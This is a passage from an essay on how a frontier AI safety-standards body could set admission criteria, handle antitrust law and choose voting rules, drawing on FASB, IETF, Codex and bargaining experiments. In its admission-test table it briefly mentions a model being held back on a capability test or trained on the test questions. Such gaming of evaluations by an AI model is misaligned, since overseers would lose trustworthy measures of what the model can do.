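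Expulsion also carries legal risks. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), the US Supreme Court ruled that a purchasing cooperative had not automatically broken the law by expelling a shop without notice or a hearing, but it left room for a stricter approach where a group has market power or controls something that competitors need. If large customers would buy only from developers certified by an AI body, expulsion could put a company out of business. Such a body should give notice, reasons and a right of appeal. It could also let an expelled company keep using the standard and submitting its models for testing, so that it loses only its vote.

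### Who counts as a frontier developer

A body that admits only frontier developers, or reserves seats for them, has to define "frontier developer." A single release can change which company has the most capable model, so the body's founders would be unwise to reserve seats for whichever companies lead when they apply.

Lawmakers have mostly relied on training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. SB 53, California's transparency law for frontier AI, sets its threshold at 10^26 and reserves its heavier duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 calculations therefore exceeds the EU threshold but not California's.

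| Admission test | Main advantage | Company it could miss | Company it could wrongly admit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The developer can estimate it before training starts | One that matches the leaders with less compute | One whose expensive model performs badly |
| Capability | It measures what the standards are about | One that hides its best model or holds back on the test | One that has trained its model on the test questions |
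| Revenue | Accountants already check it | A well-funded laboratory with nothing on sale | A large firm that develops little AI itself |

A fixed compute threshold gradually stops measuring capability. If the number of calculations needed for a given capability fell by a factor of three each year, a model that took 10^26 calculations to train today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years. Its developer would then fall below a threshold of 10^26, though the model could do just as much harm. The body would have to lower the threshold regularly, and every change would give members a chance to admit an ally or exclude a rival.

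A capability test is better in principle, but members of the body would probably write the test, and they would know how their competitors' models were likely to score. The test could also penalize caution, because a developer that delayed a release to improve its safeguards might fall below the threshold and lose its vote while a less careful company gained one. The Frontier Model Forum's definition, which looks back 12 months, partly avoids this. A charter could go further and let a member keep its seat until it fails two annual tests in a row.

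The choice of testers would cause arguments too. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* objects that METR, an evaluator that Anthropic's chief executive favours, has ties to Anthropic through a funder whose co-founder now works at the company and is married to its president. METR states that it takes no money from AI companies. A developer that narrowly failed an admission test would be quick to repeat the complaint, whether or not it has merit. It would help to use two testers, each chosen by a different group within the body, and a third to settle disagreements.

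The best arrangement probably combines compute, capability and revenue. Compute could determine which developers must submit a model for assessment, and capability could determine which of them sit with the leading developers. Revenue is a poor guide to danger but a reasonable basis for fees. A company with a powerful model and few sales would then get a vote without having to pay as much as Google.

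### What competition law allows

A body of competitors has to be careful about what it discusses, because Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide to pacts to slow AI development, explains that courts treat some agreements as illegal without considering their benefits, such as price fixing and agreements to limit output solely to reduce competition. For other agreements, courts weigh the benefits against the harm. If a court put a pact to slow development in the first category, a good safety argument probably wouldn't make it legal.

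A joint standard can affect development without setting its pace. Holland & Knight contrast an agreement between companies to slow capability development with an agreement to fund safety research jointly while each company sets its own timetable. A court would see these very differently. The table applies this distinction to decisions an AI body might make. The ratings are rough judgements, and a lawyer would want to see the details.

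| What the members agree on | Antitrust risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| How to test whether a model helps people make pathogens | Lower | Each company still decides what to build and when to sell it |
| Safeguards for models above a capability level | Moderate | Releases may be delayed, but each company works to its own timetable |
| A fixed wait before a new model can help build its successor | High | Rivals agree directly on the pace of development |
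| Release dates or a limit on training compute | Highest | The agreement restricts what rivals produce |

Safeguard rules are the hard case. Suppose five of six companies can meet a proposed safeguard immediately and the sixth would need eight months. The five may honestly consider it necessary, but they would also gain from their competitor's delay. The body could better defend the rule if independent experts had proposed the safeguard, the minutes recorded the evidence for it, and the sixth company had the chance to show that a different safeguard worked equally well. Delegates should not discuss their release schedules. If the secretariat needs the dates to plan tests, each company can provide its own in confidence.

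The US Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 gives standards bodies limited protection in antitrust cases. Courts must weigh the benefits and harms of a qualifying body's standards work instead of condemning it automatically. If the body has notified the authorities, a company that successfully sues it can recover only its actual losses, rather than three times that amount. To qualify, a body needs procedures that provide openness, a balance of interests, due process, appeals and consensus. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI might find it hard to show openness and balance if its three founders kept the votes for themselves.

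The Act protects the organisation, not the companies that take part in it. A company that packed a vote as Allied Tube did would still risk triple damages. The protection also excludes price-fixing, dividing up markets, and exchanging cost or sales information that isn't needed for work on a standard.

The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors also favor openness. Under them, a standard normally raises no competition problem if participation is unrestricted, the procedure is transparent, nobody is obliged to comply, and everyone can get access to the standard on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. An AI body that fined its members for violations would fail the condition that compliance be voluntary. That wouldn't make it illegal, but its members could no longer rely on the guidelines' general assurance and might have to defend the effects of each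 standard. Binding rules, which are the most useful for stopping companies from cheating, therefore need the most legal preparation.

Some AI companies want more freedom than these laws give them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. He accepted that some of this would be legally difficult and require government support. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller (2026) describes this as a request for an antitrust waiver that would let rival laboratories discuss joint limits on pace.

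David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, sees no need for an antitrust exemption. In a post quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if their unreleased models frightened them, and to stop pretending that antitrust law had to be suspended "so you can form a cartel". Hanley and Rao, who are critics of corporate power, reach a similar conclusion in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), where they call the request for an exemption a ruse.

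Sacks is right that antitrust law lets a company slow down on its own. But a company that does may lose customers to a rival that doesn't, which is why the companies want an agreement. His argument is stronger against a broad waiver. Rivals don't need one to agree on test procedures or how to report incidents, and a founder could start with those. If members later wanted to limit training compute, they could ask legislators for a narrow exemption that has an end date and requires a government official to attend their meetings.

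The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces both antitrust and consumer protection law, began investigating AI companies in the summer of 2026. In October it subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported that the agency was looking for possible violations of consumer protection law. Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, reported that on 26 October the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives.

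This could affect a standards body even though it isn't an antitrust case against one. If members send candid incident reports to a shared secretariat, the FTC might demand those reports too. Companies would then have a reason to write as little as possible. A charter can't keep documents from an investigator, so founders who want detailed reports may need a law that limits how the government can use them.

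### Whether safety standards shut out smaller developers

Sacks also argues that safety rules protect large companies from competition. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, quote his response to the legislation that Amodei proposed in November. He called it "regulatory capture", in which an industry's leading companies shape regulation to suit themselves. He wrote that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs, especially if they sell a single family of models, but that the rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses now use.

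He was arguing against a law, but his point about cost also applies to a voluntary standard if customers insist on it. Suppose assessing each model costs $100,000. A laboratory with three models would pay $300,000, while a software firm that has adapted an open model for 200 clients would pay $20 million, although its models are probably much less capable.

Other critics suspect the motives behind the rules. The American Conservative argues that open models may be the greatest long-term threat to Anthropic and OpenAI, and that heavy regulation would stop new companies before they could compete. 李 reports that some people in the industry also fear the planned authority could become a barrier to entry and keep open-source developers from helping to write the standards. Meta, which the planners do not expect to include in the first round of assessments, would have particular reason to complain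 if its competitors' tests later applied to its models.

One reply is that small models can be dangerous too. VandeHei and Allen note that AI safety advocates have long worried about models that people can download and customise until few safeguards remain. Another reply is that rules can exempt small companies. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, argued in October 2025 that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could benefit everyone in the industry, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Sacks had already accused the company of damaging start-ups by supporting state regulation.

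These two replies are hard to reconcile. If the standard exempts small developers, it may miss the downloadable models that safety advocates worry about. If it covers every model, Sacks is right about the cost. A threshold based on a model's capability would work better than one based on company size, because it would exempt a large company's harmless model and cover a start-up's dangerous one.

Most of the software firm's cost comes from repeatedly testing nearly identical models. The body could assess the original open model once and require another test only when a change was likely to add a dangerous capability or remove a safeguard. If 5 of the firm's 200 versions met that description, its bill would fall from $20 million to $500,000. The leading developers shouldn't decide alone which changes count, since they would benefit if every small adaptation needed a new test.

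## Choosing the voting rule

The three leading developers in the example body hold three of the 15 votes. If adoption requires 13 votes, they can block any proposal by voting together, which they couldn't do under simple majority rule.

### What a high threshold costs

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock imagined a person choosing a committee's voting rule without knowing which side of future votes they would be on. This person faces external costs, which are the harms from decisions that go against them, and decision costs, which are the time and effort members spend reaching agreement. A higher threshold lowers external costs because a proposal needs the consent of more of the people it affects, and unanimity reduces them to zero. But a higher threshold also raises decision costs, because each member whose consent is essential can hold out for a better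 deal. The best threshold minimizes the sum of the two costs. It can differ between kinds of decisions, so a charter could require 8 votes to correct a test procedure and 13 to change the charter itself.

The economist Guttman objected that unanimity lets a few members stop a proposal that would harm them slightly and help everyone else a lot. Miller and Vanberg (2013), in *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, reply that the winners could compensate the losers, since they gain more than the losers lose. That is harder in a standards body. Farrell and Simcoe (2009), in *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, point out that payments between competitors might raise antitrust problems, and that companies might submit weak proposals hoping to be paid to drop them. Instead of money, an AI body could offer the losers a longer transition period or a concession on another standard.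 Where such offers aren't enough, a high threshold will sometimes stop a standard that would have done more good than harm.

Unlike the founder in Buchanan and Tullock's theory, the founders of an AI body largely know where they will stand in later votes. A leading developer knows that a strict capability level will bind it first, so it has reason to ask for a high voting threshold. The theory also separates the harm from bad decisions from the harm of making none, which it treats mostly as lost time. With AI, new models come out while the members talk, so indecision can do as much harm as a bad rule. A founder who worries mainly about dangerous models should therefore accept a lower voting threshold than one who worries mainly about badly written standards.

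### Passing and blocking with 15 votes

If a body has n votes and adoption takes t of them, n − t + 1 opponents can block a proposal.

| Votes needed | Votes that block | Who could block by voting together |
|---|---|---|
| 8 (simple majority) | 8 | All the developers and deploying firms |
| 10 (two-thirds) | 6 | The six developers |
| 12 (three-quarters) | 4 | The four experts, or the leading developers and one ally |
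| 13 | 3 | The leading developers, the other developers or the government institutes |
| 15 (unanimity) | 1 | Any member |

With 15 votes, a three-quarters rule requires 12, or 80 percent, because 11.25 has to be rounded up. In a small body, rounding can matter as much as the fraction in the charter. If the body added a sixteenth vote, a three-quarters rule would still require 12 votes, while an 80 percent rule would require 13.

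With a threshold of 10 votes, the developers can block a standard only if all six vote against it. A standard that suits one small developer could pass even if the other five object. With a threshold of 12, the leading developers need only one ally to block a standard, and that ally might be a deploying firm that relies on their models.

A founder might try to reassure both sides by requiring a majority of the developers and a majority of the other members, much as the Montreal Protocol on ozone requires majorities of richer and poorer countries. In the example body, a proposal would need at least 4 of the 6 developers and 5 of the other 9 members. The three leading developers could then block any proposal by themselves, because the other three are only half of the developers. A proposal could therefore fail with 12 of the 15 votes, even though another could pass with 9. Requiring at least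 half of the developers, instead of more than half, would remove this veto, since the leading three would need a fourth developer to block a proposal.

Abstentions complicate the choice of threshold. Suppose the three government institutes abstain on every standard because their ministers may later have to decide whether to make it law. The result then depends on whether the charter sets the threshold as a number of members or as a share of the votes cast.

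| Rule | Votes needed from the other 12 | Opponents who can block |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of all 15 members | 10 | 3 |
| Two-thirds of votes cast | 8 | 5 |
| 12 of all 15 members | 12 | 1 |
| Three-quarters of votes cast | 9 | 4 |

When the institutes don't vote, a fixed threshold of 10 gives the leading developers a veto that the founders never meant them to have, and a fixed threshold of 12 gives everybody a veto. If only votes cast count, four members could adopt a standard for all 15 when just six vote, so the charter would also need a minimum turnout.

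A member can also lose its veto by abstaining. Under the double majority, if only votes cast count and one leading developer abstains, the three smaller developers are a majority of the five that vote. The other two leading developers can then no longer block the proposal by themselves.

ISO's enquiry vote deals with this by counting support and opposition separately. OASIS, a consortium that writes software standards, has a similar rule. According to Farrell and Simcoe, two-thirds of its members must approve a proposal and no more than a quarter may object. In the example body, that would mean at least 10 votes in favour and at most 3 against. A vote of 10 to 3 with two abstentions would pass, while a vote of 11 to 4 would fail. Four opponents can still block a proposal, as they can at a threshold of 12, but one or two absent members no longer count as opposition. This seems better than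 a threshold of 12, because a member who wants to stop a standard has to vote against it.

The SEC Historical Society's *The Richard C. Adkerson Gallery on the SEC Role in Accounting Standards* explains that a task force that settles narrow questions for FASB, the American accounting board, reaches a consensus if no more than three members object. The task force had 13 members in 2012, and FASB must ratify its decisions. An AI body could use such a rule to decide, for example, whether a near miss counts as a reportable incident. The rule would be too weak for a new capability level, because members who had not read the draft would in effect vote for it by staying silent.

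### Rough consensus

The IETF, which writes internet standards, avoids counting votes. Resnick (2014) explains in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* that the organisation is not supposed to run by majority rule. The chair of a meeting asks people to hum for or against a proposal, which shows roughly how much support it has without a count. The group has rough consensus when it has addressed every objection, even if it has not accommodated all of them.

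For example, an engineer might object that publishing a proposed test would reveal dangerous information. The group could change the test or show that the information is already in textbooks. The chair could then let the proposal go ahead, even if the engineer still disliked it.

In two section headings, Resnick takes the principle to its extreme by saying that a hundred people in favour and five against might not be rough consensus, and that five in favour and a hundred against might still be. The five opponents may have found a flaw that nobody has answered, while the hundred opponents may be repeating an objection that the group has already dealt with. This makes packing much less useful. The 230 people whom the steel companies recruited to vote against plastic conduit never spoke against it, so a chair following the IETF's approach could have ignored them.

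*Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe, 2010) describes several checks on the chair's decision. The working group gets a last chance to comment, and then a steering group of about 20 people, most of them long-standing participants, reviews the draft and invites comments from the whole organisation. The steering group also hears appeals. An AI body that used rough consensus would need similar checks, because a chair who could declare any objection answered would have more power than any voter.

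Rough consensus has problems even at the IETF. Resnick writes that many chairs have little experience of leading large groups of volunteers, that the same disputes keep returning to the agenda, and that people complain of drafts full of bad compromises. He thinks these are signs that groups aren't really using rough consensus. Even if he is right, a method that experienced engineers often get wrong would be risky for a new body whose members are suing each other or poaching each other's staff. The IETF also has no effective way to deal with one person who is holding up the work while still protecting someone with a genuine reason to reopen a decision, according to another internal account quoted by Farrell and Simcoe.

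Some disagreements about AI also have no technical answer. If a developer doubts that a test gives consistent scores, the group can run it several times and compare the results. But if an institute considers a 1 in 10,000 chance of helping a terrorist unacceptable and a developer considers it tolerable, no chair can declare that one has answered the other. Rough consensus therefore suits test procedures better than capability levels, which should probably go to a vote.

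### Votes in proportion to investment

The voting rules discussed so far give each member one vote, but some organisations give more votes to members who contribute more. According to *lit review of some international organisations*, early international bodies required unanimity, technical unions began to use majority voting in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, and commodity organisations began to weight votes after the First World War. The IMF and the World Bank have weighted votes since they were founded.

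Writers on AI have taken up the example of Intelsat. Governments founded it in 1964 to own and run a global satellite network, and members' votes depended on how much they invested. The United States, which could have built a network without the others, started with about 61 percent. A permanent agreement that took effect in 1973 tied investment to use of the network and capped any member's share of the votes at 40 percent. An important decision could then pass with the support of either at least four governors who together held two-thirds of the weighted votes, or all but three governors, however large the shares of those three.

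Suppose the example body gave each leading developer three votes. Together they would hold 9 of 21 votes. A two-thirds majority would require 14, so any 8 votes could block a proposal and the leading developers would have a veto. Under Intelsat's second route, a proposal could also pass with the support of 12 of the 15 members, regardless of their weights. The leading developers would then need a fourth member to block a proposal. Founders who have to offer the largest companies extra votes to bring them in could use such a clause to limit those companies' blocking power.

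Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) presents Intelsat as proof that countries can jointly build a technology of great commercial and strategic importance. Another Forethought proposal, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, draws on Intelsat for an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most kinds of intellectual work. Votes would be weighted, and the United States would hold 52 percent, enough to decide any simple-majority question alone. On questions that needed two-thirds, the United States could still block alone but would need allies with about 15 percent of the votes to win.

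The proposal aims to make it harder for the leading country to slide into dictatorship. Giving that country 52 percent of the votes seems an odd way to do that unless the most important decisions need more than a simple majority, though the United States may not join with less.

Intelsat is a poor model for a body that only writes safety standards. Its members paid for satellites and used them, so it made sense to give the largest investors the most votes. In an AI standards body, votes in proportion to revenue or computing power would give the most control to the companies that most need restraining.

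### Whether unanimity makes people more stubborn

Buchanan and Tullock's argument could be wrong, because members might compromise more readily if they knew that a single refusal would sink the proposal. Miller and Vanberg tested this with 48 Oxford students, half under each rule. Each group of three had to agree how to divide £20. Every student proposed a division and voted on all three proposals, and a computer randomly picked the proposal whose vote would count. If that proposal failed, the money shrank by 10 percent and the group tried again. Each student did this 15 times with changing partners.

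First-round proposals passed 87 percent of the time under majority rule and 70 percent under unanimity. Part of the difference is arithmetic, since three people had to agree instead of two. But people also became more likely to reject similar offers. When offered about 30 percent of the money, roughly what a member could in theory expect from waiting, they refused 48 percent of the time under majority rule and 64 percent under unanimity. Miller and Vanberg suggest that a person who refuses an offer under majority rule risks getting nothing in the next round, and that this risk disappears when everyone has a veto.

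The students had good reason to worry about getting nothing. In the last ten periods, 78 percent of the proposals under majority rule left one member with nothing, while almost every proposal under unanimity gave each member at least 30 percent. A failed first round cost the group £2, so the average loss from these failures was about 26 pence under majority rule and 60 pence under unanimity. A member who was left out got over £6 less than an equal share. Delay cost little because the researchers made the money shrink slowly. If the money had halved after each failure, the same failure rates would have cost the group an average of £1.30 under majority rule and £3 under unanimity.

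Unlike delegates, these students couldn't talk to each other, amend a proposal or trade one decision for another, and they had no reputation to protect. Miller and Vanberg expect that letting people state demands beforehand would add to the delay under unanimity. Their follow-up paper, *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining* (2014), found that proposals failed more often in larger groups under both rules. Unanimity caused more delay in both small and large groups, but the difference between the rules did not widen with group size, contrary to what Buchanan and Tullock had expected. A founder who wants quicker decisions could therefore consider a smaller body as well as a lower threshold.

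Majority rule can lead a group to settle too early when it would gain by waiting. Suppose three members can share 12 today or 15 next month, and each expects to get 5 by waiting. Under majority rule, today's proposer can give one partner 5, keep 7 and leave the third member with nothing. Those two agree today, and the group loses 3. Under unanimity, the proposer would have to give each of the others 5 and would keep only 2, so all three prefer to wait. Agranov, Eraslan and Tergiman (2022), in *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty*, found support for predictions of this kind in a laboratory experiment, although people under majority rule shared more equally than the theory predicts.

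An AI body could face the same choice when a much better test is a few months away. A majority whose models already pass the old test might adopt the old test immediately. Still, this is a weak reason to require unanimity, because the body can adopt the old test now and replace it later.

### When delay produces a better standard

Experiments with students can't show how long real committees take. Simcoe examined 2,601 drafts submitted to the IETF between 1993 and 2003, when the internet was changing from an academic network to a commercial one. For each working group, he measured the share of commercial organisations on its mailing list. He also compared standards with documents the IETF publishes only as informational or experimental. Both go through the same steps, but companies have little reason to fight over a document the IETF doesn't endorse.

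Each extra percentage point of commercial participation added 7.8 days to the time a standard took, relative to the other documents. Commercial participation rose by about 30 points over the period, which implies roughly eight extra months. The average standard took 774 days. Simcoe's other methods gave estimates between 4.2 and 12.3 days per point, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

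Standards with an academic or non-profit author took a further three to six months. Simcoe suggests these authors have less to trade. A company can offer to license a patent cheaply or give way on a different standard, whereas a university usually can't. Independent experts in an AI body would be in the same position, but negotiating several standards as a package would give them something to trade.

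The IETF used rough consensus throughout, so Simcoe's study can't show how much time a vote would have saved. It also leaves open whether the extra months were wasted. In earlier drafts of the study, Simcoe found that later documents cited a standard more often if it had taken longer. The extra time may have improved these standards, or people may have argued longer over the important ones.

Farrell and Simcoe published a model in 2012 to work out when delay selects the better proposal. Two sponsors each know the quality of only their own proposal. Both would gain from either standard, but the winner gains more, and neither can pay the other to give in. They hold out until one concedes. The sponsor of the better proposal has more to gain from winning and waits longer, so the better proposal wins. But the more the winner's gain exceeds the loser's, the longer they both wait.

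Farrell and Simcoe then add a neutral member who knows nothing about the quality of the proposals and can end the contest by choosing one at random. The table shows the average value of the result in their model, minus the cost of delay, when each proposal's quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100.

| How the body decides | Winner gains twice as much as the loser | Winner gains four times as much |
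|---|---|---|
| Random choice at once | 50 | 50 |
| Both hold out until one concedes | 53 | 41 |
| Both hold out, then the neutral member chooses at the best time | 57 | 53 |
| Better proposal at once, if anyone could identify it | 67 | 67 |

Holding out is slightly better than tossing a coin when the stakes are moderate, but worse when they are high, because the sponsors then lose more by waiting than they gain in quality. The neutral member improves on both. Even a member who understands nothing about the proposals can help, and independent experts should do better than chance. A charter could let the four experts choose between two rival test procedures if the other members were still deadlocked after, say, six months.

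This works only if every member prefers either proposal to having no standard, as Farrell and Simcoe assume. A developer that would rather have no standard can hold out indefinitely, and its patience is then not evidence of its proposal's quality. Large companies may also find it easier to wait than small ones. Capability levels cost developers money whichever version wins, so a long delay is more likely to help those who want no standard than the sponsors of the better one.

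### FASB's changes between five votes and four

Over several decades, FASB's trustees have changed its voting threshold three times. The SEC Historical Society gives the dates and reasons.

| From | Members | Votes needed | Votes that block | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 | 7 | 5 | 3 | Consistent with the two-thirds rule of earlier accounting boards |
| 1977 | 7 | 4 | 4 | Five votes seemed too high a hurdle |
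| 1991 | 7 | 5 | 3 | To slow down controversial standards |
| 2002 | 7 | 4 | 4 | To speed up decisions |

In 2002 the trustees of the Financial Accounting Foundation (2002) said that requiring four votes instead of five would make the process more efficient without compromising its quality. They considered cutting the board from seven members to five at the same time, but did not do so until 2008. CFO's *Can Bob Herz Make the Trains Run on Time* (2008) reports that they also voted then to keep the simple majority instead of returning to a higher threshold. Three members could now adopt or block a standard for every listed company in America. Three votes had also been enough to block a standard under the old rule of five votes out of seven. In 2010 the trustees restored the two seats.

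The original threshold was a response to who sat on the board. Colson, Benston and colleagues (2008) explain in *Response to FAF Exposure Draft, "Proposed Changes to Oversight, Structure, and Operations"* that four of the seven seats were linked to the accountants' professional institute. With a threshold of four, those members could have passed anything they agreed on. Once the board no longer had an obvious bloc of four, a simple majority could work. (They date that change to 1989, which conflicts with the Historical Society's account.) Sutton (1988), in *Constitutional changes in the FASB*, uses Buchanan and Tullock's theory to argue that an outside shock upset the balance between external and decision costs, and that a change in the board's rules restored it. He adds membership qualifications to the rules that founders can adjust to restore this balance.

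The example body could make the same kind of exchange. The companies hold 8 of its 15 votes, so outsiders have good reason to insist on a threshold of at least 10. If the founders gave one company seat to a public-interest group, the companies would hold 7, and a simple majority would be much less dangerous.

Colson and colleagues wanted FASB to return to a higher threshold. They asked how the public could accept a standard when a majority could not convince its own colleagues. They also distinguished between a board of neutral judges and a board of representatives who vote for their constituencies. If the seven members are judges who each independently assess a proposal correctly 70 percent of the time, a board that requires four votes will adopt 87 percent of good proposals and 13 percent of bad ones. Requiring five votes lowers those figures to 65 percent and 3 percent. If the members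 are representatives, requiring a fifth vote may mainly lead to another compromise, which takes time and doesn't necessarily improve the standard.

None of these accounts measures whether FASB's standards came faster or improved after any of the changes. The effect would be hard to isolate because other things changed at the same time. In 2002, for instance, FASB also reorganised its research staff, and the Enron scandal had just put pressure on everyone involved to act. The trustees lowered the threshold when they wanted speed and raised it when they wanted caution. This suggests that people close to the board expected the voting rule to matter, but it is much weaker evidence that the rule affected the speed or quality of the standards.

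### A body without a voting rule

Countries that joined the UN climate convention never agreed on a general voting rule. The draft rules of procedure for their first conference, in 1995, offered several options, including a two-thirds majority if consensus failed. Oil-exporting countries opposed majority voting. The parties have since applied the draft rules without the one on voting, so most major decisions need consensus. Amendments to the convention are an exception, since its text allows three-quarters of the voting parties to adopt one as a last resort. The parties can't easily change this arrangement, because adopting a voting rule would itself require consensus.

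They haven't agreed on what consensus means either. In Copenhagen in 2009, about half a dozen countries objected to an accord that most of the others supported, and the conference took note of it instead of adopting it. A year later in Cancún, Bolivia alone objected to a set of decisions. The chair, Patricia Espinosa of Mexico, ruled that consensus did not give one country a veto and declared them adopted. In 2012, the chair in Doha similarly passed over Russia's objection. The following summer, Russia, Belarus and Ukraine insisted on discussing how the parties make decisions, and one of the convention's permanent committees lost a two-week session to the dispute.

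Espinosa's ruling was sensible as an application of rough consensus, but the parties had never given the chair that power, so nobody could predict when a chair would use it. An AI body could end up in the same position if a few companies started work on friendly terms and put off the voting rule until they needed it. The six companies in the White House accord could soon face this problem, since they have no known voting rule. A charter should contain the voting rule from the first day, and every member should have to accept it before joining.

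### Whether the losers comply

In July 2012, the Codex Alimentarius Commission, which sets international food standards, voted on residue limits for ractopamine, a feed additive that makes pigs and cattle leaner. Its members had argued about the additive for years. Scientific advisers considered small residues in meat safe. The United States wanted a standard that would make its meat easier to export, while the European Union and China, which ban the additive, opposed one. Codex members can vote after efforts to reach consensus have failed, and a simple majority of the votes cast is enough. They adopted the limits by 69 votes to 67, with 7 abstentions. A two-thirds rule would have required 91 votes.

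The ractopamine vote settled very little. The European Union and China kept their bans, and by December Russia was demanding proof that imported meat contained no ractopamine. A vote had also failed to settle a dispute in 1995, when Codex adopted standards for growth hormones in beef by 33 votes to 29. World Trade Organization judges, who use Codex standards as a benchmark, ruled against Europe's hormone ban in 1998, but Europe kept the ban and accepted American tariffs on about $117 million of its exports a year.

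The losers in both Codex votes wanted stricter rules than the majority did, but in an AI body the losers will more often want looser ones. A company that thinks a standard is too weak can do more than it requires, but a company that thinks it is too strict may ignore it and take customers from those that comply. An AI body would therefore have more trouble with its dissenters than Codex did.

A voluntary AI safety standard is neither backed by a regulator nor self-enforcing, so it lacks what makes outvoted parties comply with other bodies' standards. The SEC recognises FASB's standards as authoritative, so companies must follow one that passed by four votes to three as closely as one that passed unanimously. Simcoe notes that internet standards, like those for plugs and file formats, are largely self-enforcing.

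A vote against a standard also gives some warning of who might cheat. As the two-developer model showed, a company that gains less from general compliance has more reason to cheat. Auditors could reasonably start with the members that voted no, but if members expect this, some that plan to cheat will vote yes to avoid scrutiny. It would be safer to audit everyone equally and use the votes only to judge how much support the standard has.

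A founder could respond by raising the threshold so that the body adopts only standards that nearly everyone will keep, but the companies least willing to comply could then block a standard. A voluntary body might do better to adopt a standard with 10 votes and make it binding only after a set number of the leading developers, perhaps two of the three, have publicly accepted it. The third could stay out, but it would have to explain its refusal to customers and governments. If the third were the company closest to a decisive lead, the other two might still decide that going first was too risky. Once a government makes the standard mandatory, the body needs the consent of outvoted members less and could lower its threshold for later revisions.

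## Deciding what applies without agreement and when standards are reviewed

Members judge a proposal by comparing it with whatever will apply if it fails. Suppose the example body rates the strictness of a standard from 0, meaning no rule, to 100. The three leading developers want a standard of 30, and the three government institutes want 80. Each side prefers whichever option is closer to its ideal, and at a threshold of 13 either side can block a proposal.

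If the old standard of 40 stays in force until members replace it, nothing can change, because the developers would block anything stricter and the institutes would block anything weaker. If the old standard lapses to 0 instead, the developers would accept anything up to 60, because 60 is no further than 0 from the 30 they prefer. An institute that made the last proposal before the deadline could get 60, and a developer that made it could get 30.

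So the institutes might do better with no rule as the default than with a moderate one, but only if they controlled the last proposal and the developers wanted a standard. Developers who preferred no rule would refuse every offer and wait for the current rule to lapse.

### The advantage of making the proposal

Baron and Ferejohn's *Bargaining in Legislatures* (1989) calculates how much the right to propose is worth. In its basic model, members bargain over how to divide a fixed benefit, for as many rounds as they need. Each round, a randomly chosen member proposes a division, and the others accept or reject it without amendment. If they reject it, everyone has lost time, and the group draws a new proposer.

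With n members and a discount factor of δ, a member who rejects an offer can expect an average share of 1/n in the next round, which is worth δ/n now. The proposer therefore offers δ/n to just enough members to win and nothing to the rest. If adoption takes t votes, including the proposer's own, the proposer keeps 1 − δ(t − 1)/n. With 15 members and a discount factor of 0.9, the proposer offers each supporter 6 percent of the benefit.

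| Votes needed | Proposer keeps | Members who get nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 58% | 7 |
| 12 | 34% | 3 |
| 15 | 16% | 0 |

A safety standard is harder to divide than money, and a good one helps people who didn't vote for it, so the advantage is smaller than in these figures. But whoever drafts a test procedure can still choose tasks that suit their own model, or offer longer transition periods only to the members whose votes they need.

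In Baron and Ferejohn's model of bargaining, allowing amendments should weaken the proposer. In a laboratory test of the model, Frechette, Kagel and Lehrer (2002) found that amendments led to more equal shares but longer delays. Proposers got more than their partners with or without amendments. Britz and Gersbach, in *Open Rule Legislative Bargaining*, reworked the theory and found that amendments tend to bring longer delays and less equal shares than Baron and Ferejohn had predicted. A founder who allows amendments may therefore get slower agreement and a less equal division than the original model suggests.

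Publishing a schedule that gives each member a turn to propose can make the first proposer more powerful. Ali, Bernheim and Fan (2019), in *Predictability and Power in Legislative Bargaining*, show that if members can rule out enough of the possible next proposers, the first proposer takes the whole benefit. Members who know they won't propose next can gain from rejecting a proposal only if the next proposer needs their votes. But the next proposer can choose among other members in the same weak position, so the share offered for their votes shrinks at every step until it reaches zero.

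Real delegates would probably reject such an insulting offer. Still, the example body could avoid the problem by choosing the proposer by lot just before each round. It could also have the secretariat's staff write the first draft, although they would then hold some of the proposer's power.

### When today's rule becomes tomorrow's default

Most standards stay in force until somebody replaces them, so a member has to consider how hard a rule will be to undo as well as whether it is a good idea now. Suppose researchers discover a dangerous weakness, and both a developer and an institute want strict limits on AI agents for the next six months. The developer expects to want the limits lifted once it has a fix, but expects the institute to want to keep them. If lifting them requires the institute's consent, the developer may vote against limits it currently supports. Likewise, the institute may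 refuse to drop a redundant test because it might not be able to get the test back if it needs it later.

Dziuda and Loeper (2016) find in *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo* that parties disagree more often when the last agreement becomes the default than when the default is fixed in advance. Negotiations can stop completely, even when preferences are very similar, if the parties are patient enough.

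An earlier version of the paper, Dziuda and Loeper (2011), includes a numerical example in which two parties choose in every period between two policies, here called a strict and a light standard, and must both agree to any change. Both parties prefer the strict standard on average, one of them much more than the other, and the same unpredictable events make it more or less attractive to both. With a discount factor of 0.95, their preferences conflict 34 percent of the time, but their votes conflict 77 percent of the time.

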